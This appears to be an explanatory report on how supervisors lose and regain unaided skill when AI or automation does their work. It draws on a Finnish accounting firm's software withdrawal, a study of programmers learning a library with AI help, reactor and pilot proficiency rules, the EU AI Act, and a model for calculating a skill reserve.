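Supervisors who fail an unaided test need retraining, but the right kind depends on whether they ever had the skill. Suppose two accountants each get 9 of 20 cases right with their software switched off. One did this work by hand for ten years before the firm automated it, and the other joined afterwards. The first may need only practice, while the second needs teaching from the beginning.

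### Why relearning is usually faster

People usually relearn something faster than they learned it the first time. Psychologists call the difference savings:

savings = (practice needed the first time − practice needed to relearn) ÷ practice needed the first time

If a radiologist first needed 200 practice scans to reach a standard and later needs 50 to reach it again, the savings are 75%. If the hospital has no record of the original training, it can estimate the savings by comparing the radiologist with beginners on the same course.

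People can retain some trace of what they learned even when they seem to have forgotten it. *Reward-enhanced encoding improves relearning of forgotten associations* reports an experiment in which people learned to match pictures with locations, sometimes for a reward, and later learned the same matches again without one. People were better at relearning the forgotten matches that they had first learned for a reward. A supervisor who fails a test may therefore not have to start again.

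More thorough practice the first time seems to help people relearn a skill. In *Effects of the amount of practice and time interval between practice sessions*, people who kept practising a movement task after they had stopped improving relearned it faster when they returned to it. The time between sessions made no difference. By the same logic, someone who read scans unaided for years should relearn faster than someone who had only just qualified when the AI arrived, though movement tasks are a weak guide to reading scans.

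But a skill that comes back quickly may not last. *A double dissociation between savings and long-term memory in motor learning* separated motor learning into a part that fades quickly and a part that persists. People relearned only the first part faster than they had originally learned it. If interpretive skills work similarly, someone could do well at the end of a two-day course and badly two months later.

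There is less evidence about complex tasks. Sauer, Hockey and Wastell (2000) trained people to run a complex automated system and tested them again later. They expected a general decline but did not find one, although people dealing with complex faults concentrated more on the main control task. This shows good retention rather than fast relearning. The students who caught up by their third attempt in Kluge and colleagues' plant start-up experiment look more like an example of fast relearning, but they had learned a fixed procedure only two weeks earlier. Neither result shows how fast someone relearns to find a tumour or diagnose an unfamiliar fault.

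Relearning can also bring back outdated knowledge. An accountant who recovers everything they knew ten years ago will apply the tax rules of that time. Even experienced people therefore have to learn some parts of the task for the first time.

### An accounting firm that withdrew its software

*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes what happened when a Finnish firm withdrew a program its accountants had relied on for years. Their longer paper on the case, *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), draws on 25 interviews with 16 people.

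The accountants kept track of how clients' buildings, vehicles and machines lost value as they aged. Finnish companies can record this loss, called depreciation, differently in their accounts and their tax returns. Someone has to carry the differences forward correctly each year, or a mismatch builds up that is hard to trace. The law offers little practical guidance, so accountants learned to interpret it mostly by doing the work.

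The 2023 paper dates the program's use from 2008 to 2015, but the earlier paper puts it at more than a decade. The program calculated both sets of figures, produced a report that matched the tax office's form, and supplied answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask. The maker updated the program when the law changed. The program could also explain its calculations, but the accountants rarely looked at the explanations.

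The firm made one accountant responsible for keeping everyone's knowledge up to date. That person had to attend outside training, which was optional for the others, and nobody tested their skills. One accountant recalled not paying attention in the firm's own training because the program would handle any new rules. Reports went out on time and the tax office was satisfied, so managers saw no reason to insist on more training.

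In 2015 the managers moved all the firm's accounting to one general system that did not handle this kind of depreciation. The accountant responsible for everyone's knowledge left soon afterwards. Three weaknesses then appeared:

- The accountants did not know everything that the program had done. One of its steps allocated the depreciation differences. While planning the new system, people had dismissed this as a "luxury feature" and left it out, without realising what it was.
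- They could not always work out how to calculate and report depreciation by hand.
- They could not explain their own figures. When the head of the department asked where some numbers in a tax report came from, one accountant answered that they came from the program's report.

No one noticed the missing allocations for several months to a year. Balance sheets no longer matched, and the tax office and clients began asking questions. The firm had to hire consultants from the program's maker to trace the missing amounts and correct the tax reports.

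The accountants recovered the skill in several ways at once.

| What they did | What they gained from it |
|---|---|
| Opened old client records in an offline copy of the program and exported its calculations to spreadsheets | Worked examples, from which they reconstructed the method for fairly simple cases |
| Studied the program's manual, tax rules and professional literature, and consulted colleagues in other departments | The rules, and advice on interpreting them |
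| Solved example cases together in workshops | Practice, with colleagues to correct them |
| Attended Chamber of Commerce courses, now compulsory | Formal teaching |
| Wrote their own manuals | A reference for difficult cases and new staff |
| Bought advice from the program's maker | Help with the hardest cases |

By mid-2017, about two years after the firm withdrew the program, the accountants' skills were clearly improving. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues give no date for a full recovery. Nobody tested the accountants before, during or after the automation, so we can't know how much of the old skill never came back. The firm permanently lost the knowledge of the accountant who left.

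Two years is also a poor estimate of how long relearning takes. The firm spent part of that time unaware of the problem, and the accountants were studying alongside their normal work. At least one of them had never managed these assets by hand before the program arrived, and so was learning the task for the first time. The papers do not compare this person's progress with that of more experienced colleagues, which would have given some idea of how much faster relearning is than learning from scratch.

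The case relies largely on people's memories, and only four of the interviewees had experienced the loss of skill themselves. The missing allocations are stronger evidence because clients and the tax office noticed the effects. Rinta-Kahila (2024) reports in *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* that the accountants' manager still considered the program highly beneficial and blamed complacency. The firm later tried again to automate the repetitive steps, but this time it expected each team to solve problems itself before turning to its leader.

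A trial run would probably have exposed the missing step before the firm withdrew the program. The accountants could have prepared one client's yearly report by hand and compared it with the program's version. A hospital or software company could do the same before changing systems. It should also keep access to the old system's work, as the accountants did, but use it more cautiously. The accountants' program applied fixed rules and had a good record with the tax office, whereas an AI's old scan reports contain some errors, so the hospital should use only scans with confirmed answers.

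### Returning after a long absence

People who come back to a job after months or years away also need to regain skills. Health regulators have to decide when such a person needs retraining, and *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia* reviews the research that might help them. Loss depends heavily on the task:

- Skills in emergency airway management and defibrillation declined four to six months after training.
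- Keyhole surgery skills declined after six to eight months.
- Skill at inserting catheters for dialysis did not decline until after a year.

Studies disagree about how much skill people lose. One earlier review found that people tested between four months and two years after training had not lost their skills completely. In another study, trainee surgeons who learned keyhole shoulder surgery on a simulator had lost the skill entirely after six months without using it. Most studies tested beginners or recent graduates, so experienced doctors may lose less than these results suggest.

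All of this evidence concerns absence from work, not automation, as does the evidence on pilots who returned after the pandemic and on those Lubold and colleagues tested after up to two years away. Someone on leave stops doing the whole job, while a radiologist who works with AI still sees patients' scans every day and may keep more of the skill. But a doctor returning from two years' leave and their employer both know that the doctor is out of practice, whereas the Finnish accountants were at work throughout and nobody noticed what they had lost.

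Research on refresher courses also shows why a test at the end of retraining is not enough. In *Effect of repeat refresher courses on neonatal resuscitation skill decay*, students' average score on a practical test fell from 16.3 at the first refresher to 14.8 two months later, while their average on a knowledge test rose from 16.6 to 17.6. A written exam would have missed the decline. The practical scores also became more spread out, so an acceptable average could have hidden some students who had fallen well behind.

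None of these studies tested a way of retraining people after AI had eroded their skills. The Finnish firm tried all its measures at once and had no comparison group, and the colonoscopy researchers did not retrain anyone. A proper trial would take supervisors who had failed an unaided test, assign them at random to different kinds of retraining, and test them again months later.

Ordinary courses in reading images offer some guidance on how to schedule retraining. *Evaluating the effectiveness of intensive versus non‐intensive image interpretation education for radiographers* randomly assigned radiographers, the staff who take X-rays, to either a two-day course or nine short workshops. The two-day course improved their reading of injuries more in the following weeks. Nobody dropped out of it, while 12% dropped out of the workshops. The comparison covered only those first weeks, so it is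 consistent with evidence that people retain a skill for longer when they spread out their practice. A hospital that needs someone back soon could start with an intensive course and then space out the practice.

### Programmers who learned a new library with AI

Never-skilling is easier to study than deskilling because researchers can start with people who all lack the skill. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a package of ready-made code for writing programs that do several things at once. More than half of them had at least seven years' experience.

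The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, using written instructions and web search. Half of them, chosen at random, also had an AI assistant that could write complete, correct solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. It tested whether they could find bugs in code, understand what code does and explain the ideas behind Trio, all of which people need when they check an AI's code.

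The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme supported the research. (The paper also gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15%, although it states 17%.) The people with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could be due to chance. All 26 of them completed both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

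The gap was largest on questions about debugging, or finding and explaining faults. People without AI had probably practised this more. They typically met three errors during the tasks, compared with one for people with AI, and more of their errors came from misunderstanding Trio itself. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, so it is less certain than the overall result.

They also watched recordings of the AI group and identified six ways of using the assistant.

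| How people used AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then let it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
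| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

People who used AI to understand the work scored about as well as the group without it, or better. But these groups were very small, and people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have been more interested or more able to begin with. Effort alone also seems not to be enough, because people who retyped the AI's code learned no more than those who pasted it in.

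The experiment measured how well programmers learned something new. None of them knew Trio beforehand, and the quiz did not test whether AI had harmed the skills they had built up over years. They took the quiz straight after the tasks, so it does not show how much either group would have remembered a month later. In a real job, people with AI might catch up once they had to fix something themselves, or they might fall further behind. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less with AI agents than with a chat assistant, because agents need less human participation. That is plausible, but the experiment did not include agents.

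### Teaching by hand first or with AI from the start

The main argument for teaching a task by hand first is that beginners learn by working out their own mistakes. An AI that prevents those mistakes removes that practice. Beginners who have never done the task also have little basis for judging whether the AI has done it well.

A second argument is that beginners are poor judges of how much help they need. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva et al., 2026) cites a study of 157 first-year medical students in which at least 95% overestimated how well they had done with simulated patients. It also warns of "mis-skilling", which means learning a flawed version of a skill that looks correct. For example, a student might learn faulty reasoning from an AI's convincing explanation.

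There are also arguments for using AI from the start. Supervisors will spend most of their working lives with it and need to learn where it goes wrong. Teaching by hand takes longer, and some of that time goes on skills the organisation has decided not to keep. The programmers who asked AI only about concepts scored nearly as well as those without it, which suggests that AI need not prevent learning. Learning by hand first does not protect a skill permanently. Some of the Finnish accountants had once done the work by hand and still lost much of the skill, although they may have relearned it faster than a beginner would.

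Tsim and colleagues propose deciding how much the AI does task by task for each learner. The AI does a task alone if the learner knows too little to contribute, supports the learner if the learner can do most of the reasoning, and works alongside the learner once the learner is competent. For some tasks, the learner works only with a human expert. This is more sensible than one rule for a whole course, but it has not been tested in a trial. A learner who hands over a task for lack of knowledge may also never acquire that knowledge, which is a weakness when training supervisors.

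The skills supervisors need in a takeover should determine whether they learn a task by hand before using AI. If they will have to do the task unaided, they should learn it by hand and start using AI only after passing an unaided test. If they will only check the AI's work, they can use AI from the beginning, provided they predict or explain each answer before accepting it. In both cases, they can ask the AI about concepts, as long as they find and correct their own errors. Shen and Tamkin's results fit this approach, but their experiment was too short to show which order produces better supervisors.

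### A retraining procedure

Suppose an accounting firm wants an accountant to be able to prepare depreciation reports without software. The firm can retrain the accountant in five steps. The numbers are only examples.

1. **Test.** The accountant first lists the steps of the task from memory. A ready-made form would give away any step that the accountant had forgotten or never known about, as the allocations were in the Finnish firm. The accountant then completes ten old client files with confirmed answers and checks a separate set of finished reports, some containing seeded errors, which the firm can score with d′. Someone should watch the screen. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway.

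2. **Find the missing component.** A step missing from the list means that the accountant does not know what the process involves. If the steps are right but the figures break a tax rule, the accountant's knowledge of the rules is wrong or out of date. If the accountant's own figures are right but the seeded errors get through, the problem is checking. The accountant's work history shows whether they ever did the task unaided.

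3. **Practise that component.** Someone who once had the skill can begin by attempting a case and then comparing the result with the correct one. A beginner needs explanations and worked examples first. In both cases, the software's answer stays hidden until the accountant has committed to one. The firm should count how many cases the accountant needs to reach the standard. An experienced person who improves no faster than a beginner probably never learned that part properly and should take the beginners' course.

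4. **Retest on new cases.** The accountant takes one test of ten new files at the end of the training and another two months later, with no extra practice in between. Williams, Baird and colleagues (2018), in *Improvement of radiographer commenting accuracy of the appendicular skeleton*, used a similar sequence to study a short course for eight radiographers, with a final test after six months. If the pass mark is eight out of ten, someone who gets 60% of such files right has a 17% chance of passing one test but only a 3% chance of passing both. Someone who gets 90% right has an 86% chance of passing both.

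5. **Return to duty under supervision.** The accountant can start preparing real reports after passing the first test, but a qualified colleague checks every report before it goes out, just as reactor operators returning from a long absence first work under supervision. The accountant starts with simple clients and moves on to those with unusual assets. After the second test and ten reports in a row without a serious error, the colleague can check only a sample. If nobody at the firm is qualified to do the checking, an outside expert will have to do it at first. The firm should retrain at least two people, so that it does not lose the skill again when one of them leaves.

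## Setting a minimum standard of readiness

The accounting firm's pass mark of eight files out of ten was only an example. To set its own standard, an organisation has to decide how ready its supervisors must be and how to check that they are. It can require a certain amount of practice, a pass in a periodic test, or a stated level of unaided performance.

| Rule | Example | What compliance shows | How someone can comply and still be unready |
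|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of practice | An airline pilot must make three take-offs and landings in 90 days | The person has done the work recently | The automation did the difficult part, or nothing unusual happened |
| Periodic test | A reactor operator must pass an operating test every year | The person could handle the test's cases on that day | The skill has faded since, or the test left out the cases that matter |
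| Level of unaided performance | Staff must catch 90% of a named error without the machine while wrongly flagging 5% of sound cases | How many of those errors would get through in an outage | The error that occurs is of another kind, or the skill fades during a long outage |

The third rule also needs a test, but the organisation bases the pass mark on how much harm it is willing to accept. The pass mark for a periodic test may not be based on harm at all.

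### Reactor operators and airline pilots

US nuclear regulation requires both practice and tests. *Conditions of licenses*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires an operator at a power reactor to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter. An operator who falls short can return only after 40 hours of shift work under another operator's direction. Those hours must include a complete tour of the plant and shift handovers, so they restore the operator's knowledge of the plant's current state as well as their skill. At reactors that do not produce power, the minimum is four hours a quarter, and an operator who falls short needs six supervised hours to return.

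The requalification rule, which FindLaw reproduces, also requires a written examination and an annual operating test. Operators practise specified abnormal events every year as well, as Gan and Gan describe. The shift rule alone does not ensure this practice, because an operator can work every required shift without meeting an emergency.

Gan and Gan report a simpler practice rule for airline pilots, who may not serve on an aircraft type unless they have made three take-offs and landings in it during the previous 90 days. But those take-offs and landings would not give pilots any practice at navigating without the flight computer, which the Boeing 747 pilots in Casner and colleagues' study did badly.

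Practice rules work even less well when the machine does the interpreting. A radiologist could read AI-marked scans for 40 hours a week and rarely search an unmarked one. A practice rule would therefore have to count unaided cases, but even 200 a year might include only one with disease.

The US regulation gives no reason for choosing seven shifts, and a newer set of reactor rules contains no such number. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Training, examination, and proficiency program*, each plant designs its own programme for keeping operators proficient, and the regulator must approve it. Operators take a requalification examination at least every 24 months. Anyone who fails must stop operating the reactor until they have completed any necessary retraining and passed a retake. A plant can therefore match the amount of practice to its own design. But an inspector can no longer judge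 compliance by counting shifts, so a lot depends on how carefully the regulator reviews the programme.

### Advice without measurement

In January 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also encouraged airlines to include manual flying in both ordinary flights and training, citing an increase in manual handling errors. That September, a joint working group of government and industry recommended giving pilots opportunities to practise flying manually.

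According to Gan and Gan, a 2016 audit by the Department of Transportation's Inspector General found that the FAA had no process to ensure that pilots who used automation stayed proficient at flying by hand, and was poorly placed to determine how often they flew by hand. The audit shows that the FAA could not have known whether its advice had changed anything, but it does not show that pilots flew by hand too little.

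The advice also covered only manual skill. An airline could have followed it fully without asking a pilot to navigate by radio beacons or diagnose a faulty instrument.

Unaided work on scans or code is easier to count than unaided work in a cockpit, because the software that hides the machine's answer can also log each case.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act deals with supervisors' competence in three articles.

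| Article | What it requires | What it leaves open | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Organisations that provide or use AI must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy | How much any individual must know | Now |
| 14 | High-risk systems must let supervisors understand their limits, interpret and override their output, and stop them | How well supervisors can do these things in practice | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
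| 26 | Organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | Which competence is necessary, and how to test and maintain it | From December 2027 or August 2028 |

Article 4 obliged organisations to ensure that their staff were AI-literate until an amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026. Under the new text, organisations do not have to guarantee any specific level of literacy in any individual. The law's preamble explains that a strict duty would not suit every organisation and would burden smaller ones in particular.

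The European Commission's *Article 14* is mainly about design. It requires the system to reach its user in a form that enables supervisors to notice malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias, and halt the system in a safe state. A supervisor could do all of this without being able to do the system's work after halting it.

Article 26 comes closer to a standard for people, but the wording in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* does not define the "necessary" competence. The competence supervisors need depends on what the organisation expects of them. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding goals: taking over when the AI fails, detecting its errors, and working with it to achieve better results than either would alone. An organisation should write down which of these it relies on, since each needs a different test.

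The Act is most specific about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as images of their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Even this rule doesn't specify how well those people must perform.

A total headcount can hide a growing load on people in one role, as Gan and Gan show with figures from ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Between 2024 and 2025, submissions rose by 59.8% and the number of reviewers more than doubled. But the number of area chairs, who weigh the reviews and help make decisions, rose by only 31.9%, so submissions per area chair went from 11.6 to 14.1.

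Articles 14 and 26 were originally due to apply from August 2026, but Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirms the later dates. Systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those for hiring, must comply from 2 December 2027. AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028, and this probably includes a hospital's scan-reading program. A model already lawfully on the market by then can stay on sale without meeting the new requirements unless its design changes significantly.

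These articles may never fully cover some products. The European Union allows the European Commission to limit Article 14 where other product law gives equal protection. Neither article applies directly to AI in aircraft, although aviation regulators must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account.

An organisation could satisfy the wording of all three articles without testing a supervisor with the AI switched off. If it wants a standard that covers outages, it will have to set one itself.

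### Why a better machine can leave people less skilled

An organisation that aims only to minimise its costs may choose to keep very little skill. In Gan and Gan's model of staff who work with an automated checker, the organisation decides in each period how much routine work to keep for practice and how much training to buy. It knows that unused skill fades, and it tries to minimise the combined cost of practice, training and missed errors.

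While the checker is working, both it and the staff contribute evidence, and the better the checker, the less extra staff skill adds. Suppose staff catch half of all errors unaided while wrongly flagging 5% of sound cases, and training raises their ability by one unit on the model's scale.

| Condition | Errors caught before the training | Errors caught after it |
|---|---|---|
| No checker | 50% | 61% |
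| Weakest of three checkers | 72% | 79% |
| Best of three checkers | 99.6% | 99.7% |

While the best checker is working, the training prevents about one extra miss per thousand errors. The training still makes a large difference during an outage, but outages are uncommon, so the organisation gives that benefit less weight. It therefore trains its staff less and lets their skill decline.

The next table adds the middle checker, and the recovery after a failure, to Gan and Gan's simulated results for the weakest and best.

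| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Best | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

Untrained people would catch 12.6%, so the staff with the best checker do little better when it first fails. They recover most of the difference within ten periods because the organisation starts rebuilding their skill at once. The simulation assumes that new training takes effect in the next period. If training took longer to work, the weakness would last longer.

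The percentages depend on the model's assumptions, but the mechanism applies more generally, with some exceptions. Some tools make an expert's judgement more valuable, for instance by revealing evidence that only an expert can interpret. Extra skill can also become more valuable as the checker improves, if the limit on false alarms is below about 2.3% and staff and the checker together still catch fewer than half of the errors.

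The length of each outage matters as well as the total downtime. Two checkers can each be down 20% of the time, one in short, scattered outages and the other in long ones. In one of Gan and Gan's examples, the first unit of skill is worth 2.46 at any time if outages are unrelated from one period to the next. If outages tend to persist, it is worth 1.98 while the checker works and 4.38 once it has failed. An organisation that follows these incentives will invest most in skill after a long outage has begun, which is too late to help with the first cases.

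### What a minimum costs, and who has a reason to pay

Requiring a minimum level of unaided performance can correct this, and in the model it adds fairly little cost. Gan and Gan required each organisation to keep enough skill to catch at least 50% of errors without its checker. Organisations with the weakest and middle checkers already met this requirement, so their costs did not change. With the best checker, the requirement raised the cost per period by about 15%, from 0.701 to 0.807. That was still well below the cost of 1.203 with the middle checker, so the requirement did not cancel the benefit of buying the better checker.

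These organisations bore all the harm caused by the errors they missed. Real organisations often don't, because some of the harm falls on patients, customers or the public. When the organisation with the middle checker bore only 30% of the harm, it kept so little skill that its staff caught 23% of errors when the checker failed, compared with 50% when it bore all of it. This is a reason for a regulator or a customer to set the minimum.

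Singh and colleagues add that a firm's choices depend on whether its workers can leave. In their model, a firm decides how much work to give to people who are less productive than its AI. Giving them work lowers output today but builds skills the firm may need when the AI fails. If workers cannot leave, the firm gives most of this work to the least skilled, because they have the most to learn and it costs little to make them useful. If workers can leave, the firm may favour the more skilled, who value a job that develops skills they can take elsewhere.

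A firm cannot keep the whole return on training people who might leave. When workers pay little attention to what a job would teach them, the model predicts that firms will develop their skills less than they would if nobody could leave. One firm may also invest in workers' skills while another simply hires from the same pool. An industry-wide minimum standard would limit this because every firm would have to maintain its own supervisors.

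The model also suggests that people may learn most from an AI that usually works but sometimes fails. As AI becomes more reliable, an organisation may have to arrange the practice its staff once got from ordinary failures.

Singh and colleagues assume that firms cannot compete through pay, and they do not test their predictions on real firms. Still, the two patterns of investment are a good reason not to rely on a team's average alone. Excellent members can give a team a good average even if the person on duty during an outage falls short of the minimum standard.

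### Calculating the reserve

A supervisor who only just meets the minimum standard when the machine fails will soon fall below it if the outage lasts and their skill keeps fading. An organisation therefore needs a skill reserve, meaning enough unaided ability above the minimum to keep supervisors from falling below it before new training takes effect.

Gan and Gan measure capability by squaring d′, the index of how well someone tells faulty cases from sound ones, and subtracting the squared score of people without the specific training. They square it because independent sources of evidence then add together. Suppose that staff must catch 90% of errors while wrongly flagging 5% of sound cases:

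required d′ = z(90%) + z(95%) = 1.282 + 1.645 ≈ 2.93

The 95% is the share of sound cases that staff correctly pass. The square of the required d′ is 8.56. In the illustration, untrained people score 0.25 on the same scale, so the required capability is 8.56 − 0.25 = 8.31.

Now suppose that staff lose 10% of their capability each period, and that new training first helps four periods after the failure. The organisation has to get through four rounds of decisions with the skill it already has. Three periods of loss separate the first round from the fourth, so:

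starting capability = 8.31 ÷ 0.9³ ≈ 11.4

The skill reserve is the difference between 11.4 and 8.31, or about 3.1 units. The table shows what it achieves.

| Round of decisions after the failure | Errors caught, starting at 8.31 | Errors caught, starting at 11.4 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 96% |
| Second | 87% | 94% |
| Third | 84% | 92% |
| Fourth | 81% | 90% |

To keep catching 90% of errors, the staff must be able to catch about 96% when the checker fails. That standard is demanding, since even the organisation with the weakest checker, which kept all its routine work for practice, had a capability of only 5.12 in the simulation.

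Accepting more false alarms makes the standard much easier to meet. If staff are allowed to wrongly flag 20% of sound cases during an outage, the required capability falls to 4.26 and the starting level to 5.8. Staff at that level would catch 79% of errors under the usual 5% limit.

Training already under way can also reduce the reserve, but only if it finishes in time. Suppose a course will add two units of capability by the third round. The starting level then falls from 11.4 to about 9.2. It can't fall further, because the staff still have to get through the second round before the course helps them.

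### Where the inputs come from

The target is a choice, and the other numbers in this calculation are assumptions. An organisation can replace the assumptions with its own measurements.

| Input | Value in the example | How to obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection target and limit on false alarms | 90% and 5% | Decide how many misses and false alarms are tolerable during an outage |
| Performance without specific training | 0.25 | Test people from the same field who have not learned this task |
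| Loss per period | 10% | Test the same staff repeatedly, and record their practice and training between tests |
| Time until new training helps | Four periods | Look up how long earlier trainees took to become competent |
| Skill already on its way | None | Count courses in progress and experienced people due to start |

The starting level would rise from 9.7 at a loss rate of 5% a period to 16.2 at 20%. The higher level means catching about 99% of errors at the outset. An organisation that needs such a high level should look for a faster way to train people or a different fallback.

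Three simplifications in the formula could make its result too high or too low. It assumes that people gain no skill from working unaided during the outage, which probably overstates the reserve needed. It also assumes that the organisation notices the failure immediately, but a failure that stayed hidden for two periods would use up part of the reserve before retraining began. Finally, it leaves out staff departures, which an organisation should include in its loss rate because an expert's resignation can remove more skill than months without practice.

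Checking the reserve also requires pooled results, because one person's score on a single test is too imprecise. The difference in d′ between catching 96% and catching 90% of errors is only about 0.5. In a test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases, the standard error for one person who catches 96% is about 0.3.

### A standard for the hospital

At the hospital whose AI reads chest scans, radiologists who meet the minimum can cover an overnight outage, because their skill does not fade noticeably overnight. The hospital needs a reserve only in case it loses the program for months, for example because the maker withdraws it after discovering a serious defect. The Finnish accountants were still recovering their skills about two years after their firm withdrew its software.

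Suppose the hospital wants radiologists to find at least 80% of dangerous conditions on unmarked scans while wrongly flagging no more than 10% of scans without one. This requires a d′ of 2.12, or a capability of 4.26 on the squared scale if untrained people again score 0.25. In the earlier refresher example, a group's d′ fell from 2.5 to 2.2 in three months. Its capability fell from 6.00 to 4.59, which means the group kept 76.5% of it.

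If the hospital would need three months to retrain its radiologists, it can use that figure directly:

starting capability = 4.26 ÷ 0.765 ≈ 5.57

This corresponds to finding 87% of dangerous conditions. The hospital's standard could then have four parts, which combine practice, testing and a required level of performance much as Gan and Gan suggest:

1. **Group level.** The radiologists together find at least 87% of dangerous conditions in the unaided test, with no more than 10% false alarms.
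2. **Individual test.** Anyone who finds five or fewer of the ten dangerous conditions in the test stops reading scans alone during outages until they have practised and passed a new test.
3. **Practice.** Each radiologist reads at least 12 unmarked scans a quarter, which the one-year refresher schedule already provides. The viewing software keeps the count.
4. **Return.** A radiologist who misses a quarter's practice first reads unmarked scans with a qualified colleague checking each one.

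Patient safety during a long outage depends on the group level. If 25 radiologists are each tested on ten dangerous conditions, the test gives 250 results, and a group with a true detection rate of 87% would usually score between 83% and 91%. It would score below 87% about half the time, so the hospital should respond to a narrow miss with a second test and aim for a level a few points above 87%. Giving different radiologists different scans would prevent one unusually hard scan from lowering the whole group's score.

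The individual test is too short to catch every radiologist whose skills have declined, so during a long outage the hospital could have two radiologists read each urgent scan. If it doesn't have enough radiologists to do this, it should hold each one to a higher standard and use a longer test to check that they meet it.
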